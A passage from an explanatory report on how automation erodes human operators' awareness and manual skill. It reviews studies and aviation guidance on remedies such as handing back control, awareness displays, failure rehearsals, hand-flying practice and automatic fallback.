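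The eye movements are also hard to interpret. Di Flumeri and colleagues had planned to treat more fixations per second as a sign of vigilance. When they found fewer, they suggested that controllers were looking at each aircraft more carefully. That could be true, but then either more or fewer fixations would have counted in the system's favor.

The researchers could not measure how well the controllers performed, because full automation left them with no actions to score. They also did not make the automation fail. They acknowledged that they needed a comparison in which the level of automation changed at random moments, since without it they could not rule out that a simple timer would work as well as the brain signals.

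A system like this also gives work to people when they are least alert. This was fairly safe in the experiment, because the traffic had few conflicts and the software highlighted predicted ones up to a minute ahead. In busier traffic, it might be better to hand work back before vigilance falls.

Handing back control on a robot-led team would mean letting people assign the jobs some of the time. This could restore both awareness and planning skill, because people would have to think about the whole schedule. In the 2014 Lego experiment, a run took an average of 897 seconds when the volunteer assigned the jobs and 550 when the robot did. If people assigned the jobs in one run out of five, the average would be about 619 seconds, 13% longer than if the robot always did. Practice might reduce the extra time, but the experiment can't show whether one run in five would be enough to keep the skill.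 Splitting the assignments between person and robot in every run would add less time, but people would practise only part of the plan.

### Showing what the machine is doing

A display can help people keep track of a task without giving any of it back to them. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested such a display in a mock disaster zone in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*. A wheeled robot followed a planned route while a remote operator, who could take over the driving at any time, looked for victims and solved unrelated visual puzzles.

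In one of their two five-minute missions, operators also saw scores from 0 to 1 for radiation, signs of human activity, and noise in the robot's navigation laser sensor. A warning sounded when a score rose. The scores replaced some of the operators' own interpretation, such as realising that scattered belongings might mean a victim was nearby.

Among the 14 people analysed, operators with the scores switched to manual driving sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040). They also reported less workload (p = 0.007) and more trust in their own awareness (p = 0.031). The scores did not significantly improve how many victims they found, how accurately they solved the puzzles or how often they got the robot to its destination.

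Ruan and colleagues tested 12 measures without adjusting for the number of tests, because the study was exploratory. None of the 12 reached the p-value of about 0.004 that a strict adjustment would have required. The researchers had also advised operators to switch to manual driving when the situation changed, so the faster response may only show that an alarm reminded people of this advice. Each version of the display was paired with a different mission layout, and more operators found the layout used without the scores harder. The researchers did not use a freeze probe, so they measured how much people trusted their awareness but not how good it was.

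*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) used freeze probes, but it showed people the robots' actions after the mission instead of during it. Its 66 participants supervised two simulated self-driving vehicles on rough terrain. When a vehicle met a serious hazard, it stopped and asked for help, and the participant drove it past. Participants also had to correct the vehicles when they marked the wrong objects as targets. The researchers froze each mission five times and asked about the state of both vehicles, for a maximum score of 30.

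Between two missions, participants reviewed four moments from the first one while an experimenter explained what they should have done. One group watched a replay with coloured outlines that showed whether each vehicle was driving normally, slowing, stopped or under human control. The replay also highlighted hazards and showed the participant's use of the wheel and pedals. A second group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third only listened to the experimenter.

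| Review between missions | Average gain in awareness, everyone | Average gain, people below average in the first mission |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with outlines | 19% | 72% |
| Screen recording | 9.7% | 22% |
| Spoken account only | 20% | 42% |

Across all participants, the differences between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and a spoken account did as well as the replay. The 28 people who started with low awareness gained most from the replay, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.10). Dallas and colleagues concluded that the replay helps people who start with poor awareness, but with only about nine people in each group, this is better treated as a hypothesis to test again.

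Awareness across all the groups rose from 22 points to 24, which was borderline significant. The study had no group without a review, so practice alone may explain the rise. Reviews take a few minutes between missions and do not distract anyone during them.

The evidence on whether displays help after a failure is limited. Ruan and colleagues' robot sounded an alarm, and the vehicles in the replay experiment asked for help, so in both cases people knew when to look. The vehicles' marking mistakes were closer to a failure without warning, but the researchers combined them with driving time in a single performance score, which did not differ significantly between the groups. They did not explain how they combined a time, where lower is better, with a count of correct decisions, where higher is better.

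A display can also fail along with the machine, as the stall warning did on Air France Flight 447 when the computers rejected the airspeed readings. If a robot has recorded a kit in the wrong place, its display will show it there. A score for sensor noise, like the one Ruan and colleagues displayed, partly deals with this problem by warning people that the robot's information may be wrong. A display can restore awareness but probably not skill, because it gives no practice in acting on what it shows.

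### Rehearsing the machine's mistakes

Trainers can also make the automation fail on purpose, so that people learn to check it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail.

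People who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors (overlooking a problem because the aid has not reported it). But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the other group did, and were just as likely to make commission errors (following the aid's advice when it is wrong).

The training seems to have made people wary only of the kind of failure they had seen. If that holds generally, a Lego team that rehearsed a robot breakdown would be better prepared for one but might still follow a schedule that sent two people to the same building station. A good rehearsal should therefore include bad schedules as well as stopped robots.

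People may remember a failure for some time. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed and whether it was the first failure they had met. They found that failures had stronger effects than good experiences with the aid. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that both novices and experts become complacent, that simple practice does not overcome this, and that training or instructions cannot prevent people from overlooking or following an aid's mistakes. Both findings can be true if exposure to failures makes some human errors rarer without eliminating them.

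A rehearsal takes little time compared with handing back control regularly. A team that does 20 runs a day completes about 400 in a month, so replacing one run a month with a rehearsal would take 0.25% of its time. But a worker who checks the robot more carefully afterwards will work more slowly, and none of these experiments measured the time spent on extra checking.

Rehearsing a breakdown could preserve some planning skill, provided people have to make a new plan. If a supervisor announces the new assignments, everyone else only practises following instructions. Rotating the person who has to plan may be worthwhile.

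### Rules on flying by hand

Aviation has the most developed guidance on practising without automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand in training, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the fault that began the emergency on Flight 447. It only recommends practice on passenger flights, in *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular without the force of law. The FAA website lists the circular as active.

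In the circular, the FAA urges airlines to let pilots hand-fly entire departures and arrivals at least periodically, and perhaps whole flights. It leaves the decision to the captain, who should consider the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This suggests the FAA did not think anyone had established how much practice is enough.

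Other aviation bodies give similar advice. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warned in a safety bulletin that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual skill. ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, distributed a regional advisory on manual flight in 2024. According to IFATCA (2026), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, an ICAO panel discussed "automation dependency" in 2025.

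Airlines do not always make it easy to follow this advice. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). Some avoided flying by hand because their airlines dealt strictly with deviations and they feared disciplinary action. Only 36% said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a report on a more recent survey of 22 airlines, also describes pilots' fear of triggering alerts in the systems that record flight data. IATA recommended that airlines encourage regular hand-flying and use flight data to monitor it without punishing pilots.

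It is less clear than the guidance implies whether regular hand-flying keeps pilots able to take over. IATA concluded that its survey confirmed a loss of skill in many pilots, but a survey can only show that pilots believe they have lost skill. Measured performance is better evidence, and the studies by Haslbeck and Hoermann and by Ebbatson both linked recent practice to more precise flying. However, neither study assigned pilots at random to extra practice or tested them in an unexpected failure.

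Hand-flying may also preserve the wrong skills. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied mostly kept their ability to steer but made mistakes in navigation and diagnosis. A pilot who turns off the autopilot while the flight computer still works out the route gets little practice at navigation or diagnosis. The FAA notes in the circular that poor thinking skills come up repeatedly in reports of manual-flying errors during unusual events. It recommends surprise scenarios, such as a visual approach from 20 miles away without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

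Hand-flying practice makes flying somewhat less precise and adds to the crew's workload, which is why the FAA wants captains to choose suitable conditions for it. But practice in safe conditions is easier than handling an emergency, so hand-flying in good weather can't replace difficult simulator sessions.

### Letting the machine handle its own failures

All these remedies assume that people will have time to use the awareness or skill they regain. In the invented driving example used earlier, an alert, practised driver needed 4.8 seconds to stabilise the car, and a driver who had lost both awareness and skill needed 8.9. With three seconds of warning, both would crash, and with ten, both would recover. Restoring awareness and skill would therefore make a difference only when the warning time fell between 4.8 and 8.9 seconds. With less warning, automatic braking would help more than driver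 training.

The case for fallback is stronger when failures are rare, because practice lowers the team's score on every run but helps only when the machine fails. If practice lowers the score by 0.1 points a run and saves 50 points in each failure, it is worthwhile only if the machine fails in more than one run in 500. If each failure would otherwise kill people, practice could be worthwhile at much lower failure rates, but only if people can act in time.

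People are also bad at staying alert for rare events. Veitch and colleagues quote a safety report in which Waymo, the driverless-car company, warned that automation can become a problem when people get tired or bored from having too little to do. A machine that can stop safely on its own does not depend on a bored person's attention.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that pilots must be able to override or disengage automation instantly and keep final authority over the aircraft. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 support this argument. Veitch and colleagues describe how a faulty sensor led an automatic protection system to counteract a stall that was not happening. The crews were the only remaining safeguard, but they did not know how to override the system.

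Designers may also underestimate how often people will have to improvise. Veitch and colleagues interviewed five navigators from two partly automated Norwegian ferries, and nine designers and researchers. The navigators thought of themselves as "backup" and described taking control as the need arose. The designers gave little weight to the navigators' practical skills except in the most controlled takeovers. Fourteen interviews can't show how common unplanned takeovers are. But a fallback designed for foreseeable failures will leave the unforeseen ones to people, who will have had even less practice if the fallback works well.

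On the ground, stopping is often a safe fallback, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. The right balance between automatic fallback and human readiness depends on the setting, so a single rule for all machines would be a mistake. Regulators may be reaching a similar view. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the European regulator was moving towards separate AI requirements for each domain.

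The two approaches can also work one after the other. A machine can stabilise the situation first, giving a person more time to work out what has happened and decide what to do. A factory robot that detects a fault could put down its kit, stop, and leave an up-to-date list of finished and unfinished jobs on a screen that does not depend on the robot. The list would help people who had lost track of the team, and the pause would give a slow planner more time. The stoppage would still reduce output, and someone would need to know how to turn the list into a new schedule.
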